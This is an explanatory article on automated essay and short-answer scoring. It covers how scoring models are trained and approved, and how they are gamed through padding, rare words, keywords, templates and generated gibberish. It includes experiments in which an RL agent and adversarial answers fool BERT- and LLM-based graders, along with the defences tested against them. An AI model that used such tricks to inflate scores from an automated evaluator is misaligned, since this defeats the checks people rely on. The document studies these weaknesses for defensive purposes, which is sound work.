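# How automated scoring models are gamed, how they drift, and why the failures go unnoticed

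## How an automated scoring model is built, approved and used

An automated scoring model is software that assigns a score to a candidate's response or application, such as an exam essay, a short written answer, a recording of someone speaking, or a résumé. In testing, the model is usually part of a larger system, the scoring engine, which also screens incoming responses and sends some of them elsewhere. *Digital Module 18* (Lottridge, Burkhardt and Boyer, 2020), a teaching unit for test specialists, defines automated scoring as the use of algorithms to score open-ended questions "by mimicking human scoring". In most systems, the model is used only to produce the score that a trained person would have given.

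Automated scoring is attractive because it is faster and cheaper than human scoring. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that Texas hired about 6,000 temporary scorers for its school tests in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the next year, once an engine had taken over much of the work. *Decision-Level Ordinal Modeling for Multimodal Essay Scoring with Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea from a 1966 system that used surface cues in the text, through neural networks, to today's large language models.

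The construct is what a test is meant to measure, such as writing ability or knowledge of biology. Nobody can observe writing ability directly, so the builders of scoring models use the nearest substitute they have, which is the scores people gave to earlier essays.

### From the rubric to a trained model

The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes how a ninth-grader's essay for the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) is scored. Before the test, the agency tries a new question in a field test, where the answers do not count towards anyone's result. Educators then apply the rubric, the written criteria for each score, to a selection of those answers and agree on examples that clearly illustrate each score. The essay rubric allows up to 3 points for ideas and up to 2 for language conventions. Would-be scorers study the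 examples, practise on others, and must pass a qualifying set before they may score anything.

Two people read each essay that goes to human scoring. If their scores differ by more than one point on ideas or on conventions, an expert decides. Otherwise the agency adds their scores, so the highest final score is 6 for ideas and 4 for conventions.

Developers train and check the model against these scores, which are known as the human reference. A poor reference produces a poor model. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2022) describes the practice of ETS, the American company behind the TOEFL English test. In ETS's experience, when agreement between two human scorers falls below 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, the resulting model is nearly always too inaccurate to use.

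According to the Texas Education Agency's technical report *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the contractor Cambium Assessment used 70% of the scored responses from the spring 2024 tests to train its models, used 15% for the step that combines them, and held back the remaining 15% for testing. Each part of the essay score had two models, one trained to predict the first reader's score and one to predict the second's. Each model assigned a probability to every possible score. The engine used these to calculate the probability of every possible total, and the most likely total became the score.

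Before training, the contractor removed the responses that human scorers had marked as unscorable, such as those that were blank, off topic, indecipherable or without any original writing. This is reasonable when the aim is to learn the rubric, but it meant the models learned from a cleaner set of responses than students submit.

### Three kinds of scoring model

Engines differ in what the model receives and in what it learns from the human reference.

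The oldest kind is a regression on measured features of the text. Software turns the essay into a short list of numbers. In a worked example for its e-rater engine, ETS lists ten, covering grammar, usage, mechanics, style, organisation, development, correct prepositions and word pairings, sentence variety, average word length and sophistication of vocabulary. The regression multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Fitting the model means choosing the weights that bring these totals closest to the human scores. In this example, no weight can be negative. Two essays with the same ten numbers receive the same score, however different their arguments. Engines for short factual answers work similarly but count other features, such as particular word sequences and keywords.

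A fine-tuned language model takes in the words themselves, in order. Developers start with a neural network that has learned general patterns of language from a large body of text, then train it further on essays scored by humans, adjusting its internal parameters until its output is close to those scores. The model learns to use whatever features of the text predict the score, including ones no rubric mentions. Developers don't choose these features and can't easily tell what they are. *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* (2025) reports that the first model of this family used in essay scoring was BERT, which Google released in 2018. These models also have a maximum input length, so they may process only part of a long essay.

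The newest method is to prompt a large language model. The model receives the essay, instructions and the rubric, sometimes with a few scored examples, and other software extracts the score from its reply. The model need not have seen any essays from the test before. *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2025) points out that without fine-tuning, nothing explicitly ties the model's scores to human ratings. Human ratings come in later, when somebody checks whether the model's scores agree with them.

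Prompting also makes scores less repeatable. A fixed regression returns the same score for the same essay every time. *Decision-Level Ordinal Modeling for Multimodal Essay Scoring with Large Language Models* notes that a prompted model's score depends on the wording of the prompt and on the settings that control how the model picks each word. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) reports an agreement of 0.682 between repeated runs of one language model, which is lower than most testing programmes would accept between two human scorers.

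The same paper describes how Wang and Gayed fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 480 TOEFL essays. The best version reached an agreement of 0.78 with human scores and clearly beat both the unmodified GPT-3.5 and the more capable GPT-4. Those models are several generations old, and the size of the gap may be different for current ones. Fine-tuning probably still has an advantage because it shows the model how this test's scorers apply the rubric, which a prompt can only describe.

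### The approval test

Once a model exists, its developers run it on the responses they held back and compare its scores with the human ones. The usual measure is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which corrects for agreement by chance and penalises large differences more than small ones:

QWK = 1 − [Σ (i − j)² × O(i, j)] ÷ [Σ (i − j)² × E(i, j)]

Here O(i, j) is the number of responses with human score i and model score j. E(i, j) is the number expected in that cell by chance, given how often each scorer uses each score. It equals the row total times the column total, divided by the number of responses. Both sums run over every cell of the table. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

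Suppose a human scorer and a model each give 100 essays a score of 0, 1 or 2.

| | Model: 0 | Model: 1 | Model: 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: 0** | 20 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| **Human: 1** | 5 | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| **Human: 2** | 0 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| **Total** | 25 | 50 | 25 | 100 |

They agree on 80 essays and differ by one point on 20. Each one-point difference counts 1² = 1, so the upper sum is 20. For the lower sum, 25 × 50 ÷ 100 = 12.5 essays would fall by chance in each of the four cells where the scores are one point apart, which adds 50. Another 25 × 25 ÷ 100 = 6.25 would fall in each of the two corner cells, where the scores are two points apart and each essay counts 2² = 4, which also adds 50. The lower sum is therefore 100, and QWK is 1 − 20 ÷ 100 = 0.80.

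If the totals and the 80 agreements stay the same but all 20 disagreements are two points wide, the upper sum rises to 80 and QWK drops to 0.20.

By custom, QWK between model and human should be at least 0.70. The reason, according to *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023), is that a model at that level accounts for roughly half of the variance in scores (0.70 squared is 0.49). This is a fairly forgiving threshold. *Establishing Standards of Best Practice in Automated Scoring* (Wood, Yao and colleagues, 2021) lists it with several other rules. For example, QWK between model and human should be no more than 0.10 below QWK between two humans, and the rate of exact matches should be no more than about five percentage points below the human rate.

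Another of these rules concerns severity, which is how far a scorer's marks are below or above a reference on average. In the table above, both averages are 1, so the model is neither harsher nor more lenient than the human scorer. The standard check divides the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation of the scores, and the result should be between -0.15 and 0.15. On one Texas reading question for third-graders, worth up to 2 points, people gave an average of 0.81 and the engine gave 0.91. The engine was more generous, but it passed because the standardised difference was 0.13, just within the limit.

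Texas's essay models were well above the QWK threshold, at 0.83 to 0.93 on the held-back responses. QWK can be high even when engine and human scores often differ. For the ideas score on the fourth-grade essay, engine and human totals matched exactly on only 48% of responses, yet QWK was 0.88, because most of the totals that didn't match differed by one point on a scale of 0 to 6.

ETS describes the thresholds as checkpoints within a wider judgement rather than strict gates, and Texas's results show why a programme might want that flexibility. On one tenth-grade question, the engine matched the human score on 77.0% of the held-back responses, while two people matched each other on 84.1%. That gap of 7.1 points was wider than the rule allows. On a random sample of about 45,000 live responses, the gap shrank to 4.6 points and the question passed.

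### Live scoring and routing

When the ninth-grader's essay arrives, it is first checked against simple rules. If it has eight words or fewer, or copies at least 80% of its text from the passage or the question, it receives a zero and goes no further. Otherwise the engine scores it and determines whether a person should score it too. Such rules are known as routing.

In Texas, an essay can go to a human scorer for three reasons. About one response in ten is chosen at random, as a running check on the engine. Others go because they look unusual, for instance because too many of their words never occurred in the training sample. The rest go because their confidence values are in the lowest tenth. A separate small model produces these values. Cambium fits it on the held-back responses to predict, from the pattern of the scoring models' outputs, whether the engine's score will match the human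 one. In all three cases the human score replaces the engine's, which happens to roughly a quarter of all responses.

Other programmes combine human and model scores differently. Some average the two and bring in a second human scorer if they are far apart. More cautious programmes report only human scores and use the model to flag those that look wrong. Others use the model alone, which Wood and colleagues consider more suitable for low-stakes tests and practice tools than for exams with serious consequences.

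Résumé screening uses the same technology without most of these procedures. An employer's software may rank applicants by how well their résumés match a job advertisement, but there is often no agreed correct score for a résumé. Recruiters seldom score applications twice against a common rubric. Past hiring decisions could serve as a reference, but they reflect the preferences of the people who made them, and job performance is known only for applicants who were hired. An employer can still check whether the software agrees with its recruiters, but it is much harder to tell which is right when they disagree.

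### Gaming, data shift and model change

A model can pass its approval test and still go wrong in use. One cause is gaming, which is raising a score by means that do not reflect the construct, whether or not the candidate intends to deceive. For example, Wood and colleagues warn about a model that relies mainly on word count, which would let candidates gain marks by padding. A student who pads because a teacher recommended long essays is gaming the model just as much as one who has studied its weaknesses.

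Responses can also change without anyone trying to gain from it. Call the response X and its correct score Y. In testing practice, Y is idealised as the average of the scores that all suitably trained people would give. A model learns the relation between X and Y from a sample, which can go out of date in two ways. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (Lee, Frenk and colleagues, 2025) defines both in terms of probability.

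In the first, the mix of responses, P(X), changes, but any given response deserves the same score as before. This happens when another country adopts a test and its students make errors that were rare in the training sample. In the second, P(Y|X) changes, which means the same response now deserves a different score. Suppose an exam board revises its rubric so that an essay must cite evidence to earn the top mark. An essay that deserved a 5 without citing evidence now deserves a 4, but a model trained on the old scores will still give it a 5.

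Both count as data shift. Every model that Lee and colleagues tested lost accuracy on later school years, though these models predicted whether a pupil would answer the next exercise correctly and did not score essays.

Model change alters the scorer itself, through retraining, a new version or new settings. It can be routine and well meant. Texas first scored its spring 2024 responses with models trained on earlier data, mostly from field tests. It then retrained the models on a sample of those responses and rescored everything, so the same essay could receive two different machine scores within weeks. Data shift and model change can each cause drift, a change over time in how scores relate to the quality of the work.

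The approval test offers limited protection against any of this. Developers train a scoring model to predict the scores that people gave to past, mostly honest responses, and the customary thresholds test only how well it does that. Field-test answers do not count toward students' scores, so the students who write them have little reason to game the engine. Retraining on live responses adds answers from students who have something to gain, but those answers show only how students wrote that spring. Texas also excludes responses that people or the engine have flagged as unusual, both when it trains its models and when it calculates agreement statistics. ETS recommends further evidence, including checks that nonsense does not earn high marks, but the customary thresholds do not require it.

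## Length, vocabulary and keywords: scores gained without better answers

A scoring model rewards whatever accompanied high human scores in its training sample. In timed exams, good essays are usually long, because people who write well also tend to write quickly. Good essays also usually have a wider vocabulary, and good short answers usually contain the terms a teacher expects. A model can measure these features, so it uses them as proxies, or stand-ins, for quality. But a candidate can write more, vary the vocabulary or include the expected terms without giving a better answer.

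Ellis Page, who developed the first essay-scoring system in the 1960s, was open about using proxies for good writing. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) quotes his example of word choice. A computer could not judge whether a word was apt, but it could calculate the proportion of an essay's words that were missing from a list of common ones, and Page hoped that this would approximate good diction. Les Perelman, a persistent critic of automated scoring who directed writing programmes at MIT, compares a proxy to a home library, whose owner is probably well read, although an interior decorator could have bought the books by the shelf-foot.

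Suppose an engine scores essays from 1 to 6 with this formula, invented for illustration:

score = 1 + 0.005 × words + 0.05 × rare words + 0.25 × keywords from the question

A candidate writes 300 words, including 10 rare words and 4 keywords. The score is 1 + 1.5 (length) + 0.5 (rare words) + 1 (keywords) = 4. The candidate then adds 200 words of filler, swaps 10 ordinary words for rare ones and adds 2 more keywords. The score rises to 1 + 2.5 + 1 + 1.5 = 6. The argument hasn't changed, and a human reader would probably prefer the first version.

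The developers may have fitted this model correctly. The weight of 0.005 means that, among past candidates with similar vocabulary and keywords, essays 100 words longer scored half a point higher on average. Adding 100 words to an essay doesn't necessarily make it half a point better, but the engine raises the score by that much anyway. The approval test can't reveal the difference, because longer essays do tend to be better when most writers are honest.

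Fine-tuned and prompted language models can depend on proxies too, though outsiders have to find out which ones by experiment.

### Two decades of fooling e-rater

ETS began testing its own e-rater engine early. For *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), specialists in writing, linguistics, language testing and software wrote essays that they expected e-rater to score too high or too low. Human readers also scored the essays.

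*Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement by NCTE, the American association of English teachers, summarises the results. Two human readers scored within one point of each other on 92% of the essays, but e-rater scored within one point of the readers on only 65%. Its scores were more often too high than too low. It gave the top score, 6, to some essays that repeated whole paragraphs and to some that used key phrases from the question but simply agreed with an argument they were supposed to analyse. Subtle transitions and frequent literary allusions tended to lower the score.

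We can infer little about ordinary essays from the 65%, because these writers were trying to cause disagreement. But people who understood the engine could exploit it, in one case just by copying and pasting. In a later summary, *Stumping e-rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) reported that ETS had responded by adding flags for such essays.

Defenders of automated scoring also argued that experts might fool an engine but students could not. Perelman writes in *BABEL Generator* that he set out to test this claim with something less intelligent than any student. In 2014 he and three undergraduates wrote the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, which takes up to three keywords and produces roughly grammatical but meaningless paragraphs full of rare words. One essay, generated from "snow" and "holidays", includes the sentence "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?"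 The team met once a week and finished in four weeks.

Perelman then paid to submit BABEL essays to ETS's practice website for the GRE, the American test for admission to graduate school. E-rater scored 38 of them, giving 16 essays a 6, 18 a 5, and four a 4.

E-rater tended to give longer BABEL essays higher scores. BABEL generated about 500 words at a time, so Perelman made longer essays by shuffling together the paragraphs of two outputs based on the same keywords. All four essays that received a 4 had fewer than 540 words, and no essay with fewer than 890 received a 6. All 38 essays were gibberish, so the quality of their arguments can hardly explain the difference. E-rater did have an upper limit on length, and a submission of 1,071 words received a zero.

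These were practice scores, however. On the real GRE, a person also scored every essay, and e-rater's score counted only if it closely matched the person's. Otherwise a second person scored the essay, so a BABEL essay would have failed.

ETS nevertheless built a detector. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018), Cahill, Chodorow and Flor generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays for 100 questions from five writing tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5, and none of its existing warnings went off. The 2016 version, which had new measures of coherence and grammar, gave noticeably lower scores on three of the tasks, though still much higher than the essays deserved.

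Cahill and colleagues explain that a regression uses only the value of each feature, with no check on whether the values are plausible. BABEL essays have hardly any spelling mistakes, plenty of transition words and a very sophisticated vocabulary, so their total scores are high. But their vocabulary was so far outside the human range that the BABEL essays and the genuine ones did not overlap at all on the measure of vocabulary sophistication. E-rater had already calculated this evidence of gaming, but the regression counted it in the essay's favour.

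The detector is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that use the same numbers to vote on whether an essay belongs with the BABEL examples or the human ones. It made no errors on 41,260 essays kept out of its training. The ETS team then ran it on 434,656 essays from real high-stakes tests, and it flagged fewer than 100. Human scorers had judged nearly all of those unscorable or given them the lowest score, so the detector did little harm to honest candidates.

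A more general check of whether an essay's words belong together worked less well. The ETS researchers represented each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts had similar lists, and then averaged the similarity over all pairs of words in an essay. BABEL essays averaged 0.09 to 0.10 on each of the five tasks. Genuine essays averaged 0.11 to 0.14 on four of them, but only 0.10 on the task that asked candidates to compare two sources, where the two groups overlapped considerably. On that task, a cut-off strict enough to catch the BABEL essays would also have flagged many genuine ones.

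Perelman replied in 2020 that the detector solves a problem that doesn't exist, because no student can run BABEL in an exam room. But students can learn its methods by writing at length and memorising long, rare words, and a detector trained on pure gibberish would almost certainly miss such a student's essay. He also pointed out that the 2016 engine still gave a 5 to nearly all the BABEL essays on the task with two sources.

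On the first point, ETS and Perelman largely agree. Cahill and colleagues call BABEL an extreme case that no student is likely to reproduce, and accept that essays mixing some nonsense with reasonable text may be harder to detect. But they doubt that such essays would fool an engine as well as BABEL's do, and they describe an earlier ETS experiment that gives this some support. Researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, as a candidate with a memorised list might, and the score stayed the same for 80% to 90% of essays. Perelman fairly objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay, although a candidate who has to find the substitutes under time pressure may not manage many more.

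BABEL is good evidence that e-rater could give a high score to a meaningless essay, though it is little help in estimating how much an ordinary candidate could gain.

### What real candidates do

The clearest case comes from Edgenuity, a platform many American schools used to teach online in 2020. Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades* describes Lazare Simmons, a 12-year-old in Los Angeles who got 50% on his first history assignment. His mother, Dana Simmons, thought the teacher might be strict, until Lazare told her that the mark had appeared less than a second after he submitted his answers.

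Simmons, a historian at the University of California, worked out by trial and error how to score well with the software. The Independent quotes her method of writing two full sentences followed by a "word salad" of every term that might apply. Her son's marks rose to 100%. Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system* reports that other pupils found they could get full marks by pasting the question into the answer box. More than 20,000 American schools were using the platform, though short-answer questions made up only a small part of the work.

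According to the education blog Curmudgucation (2020), Edgenuity replied that its algorithms were not supposed to "supplant" teachers' grading. But a pupil who sees a mark appear immediately has little reason to think that a teacher will revisit it.

Manzo (2017) describes a class of 12- and 13-year-olds in Irvine, California, who discovered that an essay-grading program gave higher scores for certain predictable words and phrases, whatever the quality of the work. They called this trick "schmoozing". Their teacher, who still read some of the work herself, thought they would find her harder to fool.

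Formal exams offer less direct evidence. Perelman recounts a writing teacher's 1983 description of a batch of placement essays at Brooklyn College, in which paragraph after paragraph used the same connecting words ("however", "accordingly", "therefore") in the same order. Human readers saw at once that the students had been coached in some way. No machine was involved, and candidates were evidently writing to a formula long before engines scored their essays. Perelman argues that an engine would have rewarded the connectives.

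He also cites ETS research on the GRE, in which e-rater scored essays from mainland China more than half a point higher on average than human raters did. The ETS researchers thought one reason might be coaching schools, which encourage students to memorise large chunks of text. Perelman suggests another reason, which is that e-rater misses about half of all errors with "a" and "the" and so would favour native speakers of Mandarin. We can't tell from the gap alone which explanation is right, and only the first would count as gaming.

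In the detector trial, fewer than 100 of 434,656 real essays resembled BABEL's output, which suggests that hardly anyone taking those tests was attempting complete nonsense. Nobody had trained the detector to find padding or a few memorised words, so the trial doesn't show how common those were.

Students can also learn more about the scorer from homework than from an exam. Simmons could experiment because Edgenuity returned a mark at once, whereas an exam candidate usually gets one attempt and no score until later. Practice websites narrow this difference, since a coaching company can pay for practice scores as Perelman did.

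### Measuring how easily an engine can be gamed

Anecdotes and stunts don't show whether one engine is easier to game than another. Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, proposed a way to find out. Take a set of real responses and score them. Alter every response by a known gaming strategy, such as repeating the whole text, and score them again. The average change is the engine's susceptibility to that strategy, or "score lift":

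lift = (1 ÷ N) × Σ [Score(altered response i) − Score(original response i)]

N is the number of responses, and the sum runs over all of them. In the invented formula above, adding 100 words of filler to every essay gives a lift of 0.5 if no essay is already near the maximum.

The measure is cheap because it needs no new human scores, but it assumes that the alteration doesn't raise the score the answer deserves. That assumption is safe for repeated text but less safe for words taken from the question, which might occasionally complete a half-finished answer.

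*Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines* (Higgins, Bejar and colleagues, 2019), a patent granted to ETS, gives results for three open-source engines on ten questions. The engines had done well in a public competition on scoring short answers. The researchers repeated each response up to two extra times, added up to 30 words from the question, and added up to 30 words from a list of academic vocabulary. They also tried these changes in combination.

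Repeating the answer two extra times, with no other change, raised scores by only 0.18 points on average in the most vulnerable engine, and by less in the other two. Adding words from the question raised scores in all three. In the most vulnerable engine, the best combination of strategies added more than a full point on four of the ten questions. A strategy that looks harmless when tested alone may raise scores much more when combined with another. Because the number of combinations grows quickly, the patent describes search methods that skip the unpromising ones.

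According to Cahill and colleagues, Higgins and Heilman also concluded that nobody can predict how susceptible an engine is to gaming from its design alone, so someone has to test it. The result covers only the strategies that the testers thought of.

### A grader probed by trial and error

Software can get round that limit by searching for the strategies itself. In *Auditing an Automatic Grading Model with deep Reinforcement Learning*, Condor and Pardos (2024) did this with a short-answer grader, a version of BERT that they had fine-tuned on human ratings of answers to a single middle-school science question. The question asks how the pitch changes when you tap a full glass of water instead of an empty one, and the ratings run from 1 to 5. On answers held back from training, the grader reached a QWK of 0.79, above the customary threshold of 0.70.

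Their attacker was a reinforcement learning agent, a program that tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns to choose the actions that earn higher rewards. It began each round with a real pupil's answer. At each step it could add one of ten set phrases to the beginning or the end, or delete a fifth of the text, which gave it 25 possible actions. It had at most eight steps and no access to the rubric.

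After each step, the grader assigned a probability to each of the five ratings. The average of the ratings, weighted by these probabilities, is the expected rating, and the reward depended on how far it rose:

reward = 3 × (new expected rating − old expected rating) − 1

The final −1 penalizes every revision, so a revision increased the agent's reward only if it raised the expected rating by more than a third of a point. This pushed the agent towards the quickest way to get a high rating.

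Condor and Pardos ran three experiments of ten training runs each and examined the 5% of rounds with the highest total rewards. In the first experiment, the ten phrases were correct ideas from the rubric, such as "water has more mass". The agent needed 3.4 steps on average. In 26% of these rounds it added the same phrase more than once, and in 161 of 9,125 it added a phrase at least three times in a row.

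In the second experiment, the phrases used relevant vocabulary but should have earned no credit. Some were false and others empty, such as "tapping the glass" and "I am not sure". The best rounds relied almost entirely on two false phrases. "Sound is more dense" accounted for 84.3% of the agent's actions and "frequency is height of wave" for another 14.8%. The agent repeated itself in 86.6% of rounds. In one, a pupil had written that the waves travel farther and make a higher pitch, and adding "sound is more dense" twice reached the target.

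In the third experiment, the agent could choose from all 20 phrases. It chose correct ones 90% of the time, so the grader rewarded correct physics more reliably than incorrect physics. About 95% of the unhelpful phrases the agent chose were "sound is more dense".

The second experiment is the strongest evidence that scores can rise without better answers. In the first, the agent added correct statements, so some of the revised answers may have deserved a better mark. Adding "sound is more dense" doesn't justify one. Condor and Pardos think the grader responded to "more dense", a term that good answers also contain.

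The percentages come from the best 5% of rounds, so they show which methods the agent used most in those rounds, not the chance that a given trick would work on a given answer. The experiment also covers only one question and one grader, and human scorers did not mark the revised answers. Pupils don't get thousands of attempts with a precise reward after each. But the false phrase is a common misunderstanding listed in the rubric, so pupils may well write it sincerely, and this grader might give them credit for it.

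### Listing several diagnoses in a medical exam

Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*, tested attacks and defences on a much larger set of 36,735 real answers to 71 questions. Each question describes a patient and asks for something such as the most likely diagnosis. Most of the team work at the National Board of Medical Examiners, the American organisation that developed the exam.

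To score a new answer, the scoring model ACTA finds the most similar answer that people have already marked. If the two are close enough, it copies that answer's mark of correct or incorrect. On real answers, ACTA's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers, was 0.98 out of 1.

The researchers then simulated three things that a student who didn't know the answer might do:

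- copy words from the description of the patient;
- summarise the case, for which they used ChatGPT;
- give several answers at once, one correct and the others plausible but wrong, which the exam's rules treat as incorrect.

They measured the false positive rate, the share of these answers that ACTA marked correct. They then tried adversarial training, adding examples of gaming, labelled as incorrect, to the training data. One version of the model was trained on all three strategies, while another was trained on two and tested on the third. They also tried an ensemble of ACTA and four other language models trained on medical text, and separately had GPT-4 mark the answers.

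| False positive rate | Words from the case | Summary of the case | Several answers at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTA before adversarial training | 6.1% | 18.9% | 43.5% |
| Trained on all three strategies | 1.7% | 3.6% | 4.1% |
| Trained on the other two only | 6.7% | 4.0% | 6.7% |
| Ensemble, trained on all three | 1.4% | 2.9% | 3.5% |
| Ensemble, trained on the other two only | 4.0% | 2.9% | 6.8% |
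| GPT-4 | 11% | 3% | 1% |

Listing several answers was by far the most successful strategy. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had put its success rate higher, at 57%. The scoring method probably explains much of the strategy's success, because a list that includes the right diagnosis will often resemble a stored answer that gives only that diagnosis.

Training on all three strategies cut false positive rates sharply without hurting performance on real answers. Training on two strategies and testing on the third was less dependable. It helped a great deal against summaries and lists, but the false positive rate for copied words rose from 6.1% to 6.7%. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues take the experiment as a sign that defences can carry over to strategies missing from a model's training, though for ACTA alone this was true of two strategies out of three. The ensemble lowered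 the rate for copied words to 4.0% without training on that strategy, compared with 1.4% when examples of it were included.

GPT-4 had different weaknesses. Lists fooled it least often and copied words most often. It sometimes seems to have worked out the diagnosis from the question and given the student credit. It also accepted some answers that only described the illness. For example, it accepted a summary saying that a man on anti-malaria drugs showed signs of hemolysis, the breakdown of red blood cells, although the question required the underlying cause, an enzyme deficiency. The team tested only 100 answers per strategy, so the gap between 1% and 3% means little. GPT-4 is also an old model now.

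Like the agent's revisions, these answers came from a laboratory, and the three strategies are not equally realistic. A medical student is unlikely to type random words from the question in a final exam. Giving two diagnoses when unsure is the most realistic of the three, and the student may not even think of it as cheating. It was also the strategy that worked best before the defences were added.

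### Current language models and style

In spring 2026 a team led from Cambridge tested whether newer, prompted models still have these weaknesses. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* compares human marks with those of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology essays from three British universities. The essays were real coursework and exam answers, marked out of 100 in the usual way. The team tried 27 combinations of prompt settings for each model and kept the best.

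Agreement with human examiners was modest. When the team combined the three models, QWK was 0.61 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.33 at Manchester Metropolitan. The models also bunched their marks towards the middle, so a weak student would have benefited without doing anything. An essay that examiners had marked at 50 typically gained several points, and one marked at 75 typically lost several.

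The researchers then measured four groups of surface features in every essay: word count, range of vocabulary, sentence complexity, and links between ideas, such as linking words. All four had a small but statistically significant relationship with the models' marks. Range of vocabulary was the strongest predictor of the combined mark, with an effect that OpRaise calls small to medium. Claude and Gemini were more sensitive to it than GPT. The four groups' relationships with human marks were close to zero.

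The models' marks correlated with length, vocabulary and sentence complexity, but nobody altered an essay to see whether its mark changed. The data therefore don't quite establish that the models gave higher marks "based on" those features, as the University of Cambridge press release *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* says. Essays with a wide vocabulary may have had some other quality that raised the models' marks but not the examiners'. Human marks are also less consistent than the models' marks, which barely changed when the team repeated the scoring. Random variation in a set of marks weakens its correlation with everything else, which could explain part of the difference between the human and model results.

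Still, the three models agreed much more closely with one another than with the examiners, and QWK was above 0.74 for every pair of models. If all three are biased toward elaborate prose, checking one model's scores against another's won't reveal the bias.

*Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (March 2026) reports an experiment on one scoring system based on a large language model. Duplicating text generally lowered its scores, whereas in earlier studies of other kinds of engine it had raised them. A pupil who pasted in the same paragraph three times, which had once been enough for a 6 from e-rater, would probably have lost marks here. Spelling mistakes had no noticeable effect until they reached more than 30% of characters, and sophisticated writing made little difference. Off-topic answers often received the lowest possible score.

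The two findings are compatible. Repeating a paragraph makes an essay longer but adds no new vocabulary, and a language model can easily detect it. A longer essay with varied words and well-linked sentences lacks this repetition and is closer to what a coached candidate would write. To find out how much such a candidate could gain, OpRaise would have to apply Higgins and Heilman's method to the same 761 essays by rewriting them in a more elaborate style, without changing the content, and scoring them again.

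## Memorised templates and the decay of detectors

Long, varied prose with plenty of linking phrases is easy to learn by heart. A template is a memorised text with gaps, which the candidate fills with words from the question. Test-preparation websites publish templates for all the major English tests. Pearson tried to stop candidates from using them in the Pearson Test of English Academic (PTE).

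Pearson, a British education company, launched the PTE Academic test in 2009 and still scores it mainly by machine. Universities use the results for admissions and governments use them for visas, so a few points can decide where someone lives. According to Pearson's *PTE Academic Scoring Information for Teachers and Partners*, the essay makes up about 31% of the Writing score, and a task called Describe Image makes up about 31% of the Speaking score. Test takers therefore have good reason to memorise a template that works on either task.

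### One text for many questions

*Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an essay template found online. The template opens with "One of the most conspicuous trends of today's world" and continues through to a conclusion, with roughly 225 fixed words and only four gaps to fill. A PTE essay should be 200 to 300 words, so the memorised text alone meets the length requirement.

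If the question is whether employers should adopt a four-day week, the candidate puts "a four-day week" in most of the template's gaps, adds a benefit such as "better health", and ends by declaring its benefits "too great to ignore". For a question about free public transport, the candidate changes only a few words. The supporting arguments are about productivity, prosperity and broader horizons, which a writer can claim for almost anything. This makes a template more useful than a memorised essay, which would fit only one of the test's large pool of questions.

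Templates for speaking are cruder. In Describe Image, candidates study a picture or chart for 25 seconds, then talk about it for 40. Hughes and Clesham (2024), in *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems*, a Pearson report, give an example in which the speaker admires the picture, then lists three colours and three numbers. Some candidates choose these before the test, so the picture may not contain them. They say this template doesn't score particularly well. Hughes and Clesham also describe candidates whose coaches have told them to speak robotically or put on a British accent, in the mistaken belief that the software prefers it.

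*Test-takers have a say* (2023), an interview study, mentions an English tutor who routinely took English tests to check that such strategies worked.

It is harder to establish how many points memorised templates add. *A Case Study of Washback and Test Preparation of the New Version* (Zou, Zheng and Wang, 2025) summarises earlier interviews with people who had taken the PTE more than once. They gained most in speaking, and some said that practising particular speaking tasks had raised their scores dramatically. But their spoken English may also have improved, and their accounts don't show how much of the gain came from that.

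### Why the relevance check and human raters missed them

The PTE has always had what Pearson calls a content gatekeeper, a set of rules that give a response zero if it is off topic, unintelligible, the wrong length or not in English. These rules caught simple templates unrelated to the question. Later templates were harder to catch because test takers inserted the topic, so each essay looked relevant when read alone.

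The engine's method of scoring content probably made it easier for memorised templates to score well. Pearson (2019) explains that the engine compares each essay with a large set of essays already scored by people, and bases the content score partly on the ones it most resembles. An essay that repeats the topic and uses the usual language of argument may well resemble competent essays on the same question. In the field tests used to build the engine, its writing scores had a correlation of 0.88 with human scores, slightly better than the 0.87 between two humans, but those candidates wrote before anyone had a reason to design templates for the PTE.

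Human raters have a different difficulty, because they judge one essay at a time and the best evidence of a template is repetition across essays. Samant and colleagues report that a rater who sees a template for the first time often gives the candidate the benefit of the doubt. The rater recognises the template only after meeting nearly the same wording several times, and by then the earlier essays already have their scores.

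ETS tried giving its raters examples of memorised material to consult. TOEFL Resources' *my final word on templated responses*, a teacher's blog post about a chapter by three ETS researchers, reports that the raters became oversensitive to memorised language and scoring became too slow. The raters also had to decide how much memorised language was acceptable. Phrases such as "in conclusion" help to organise an answer. The ETS researchers recommend scoring these phrases on their merits, while a fully memorised response should get zero.

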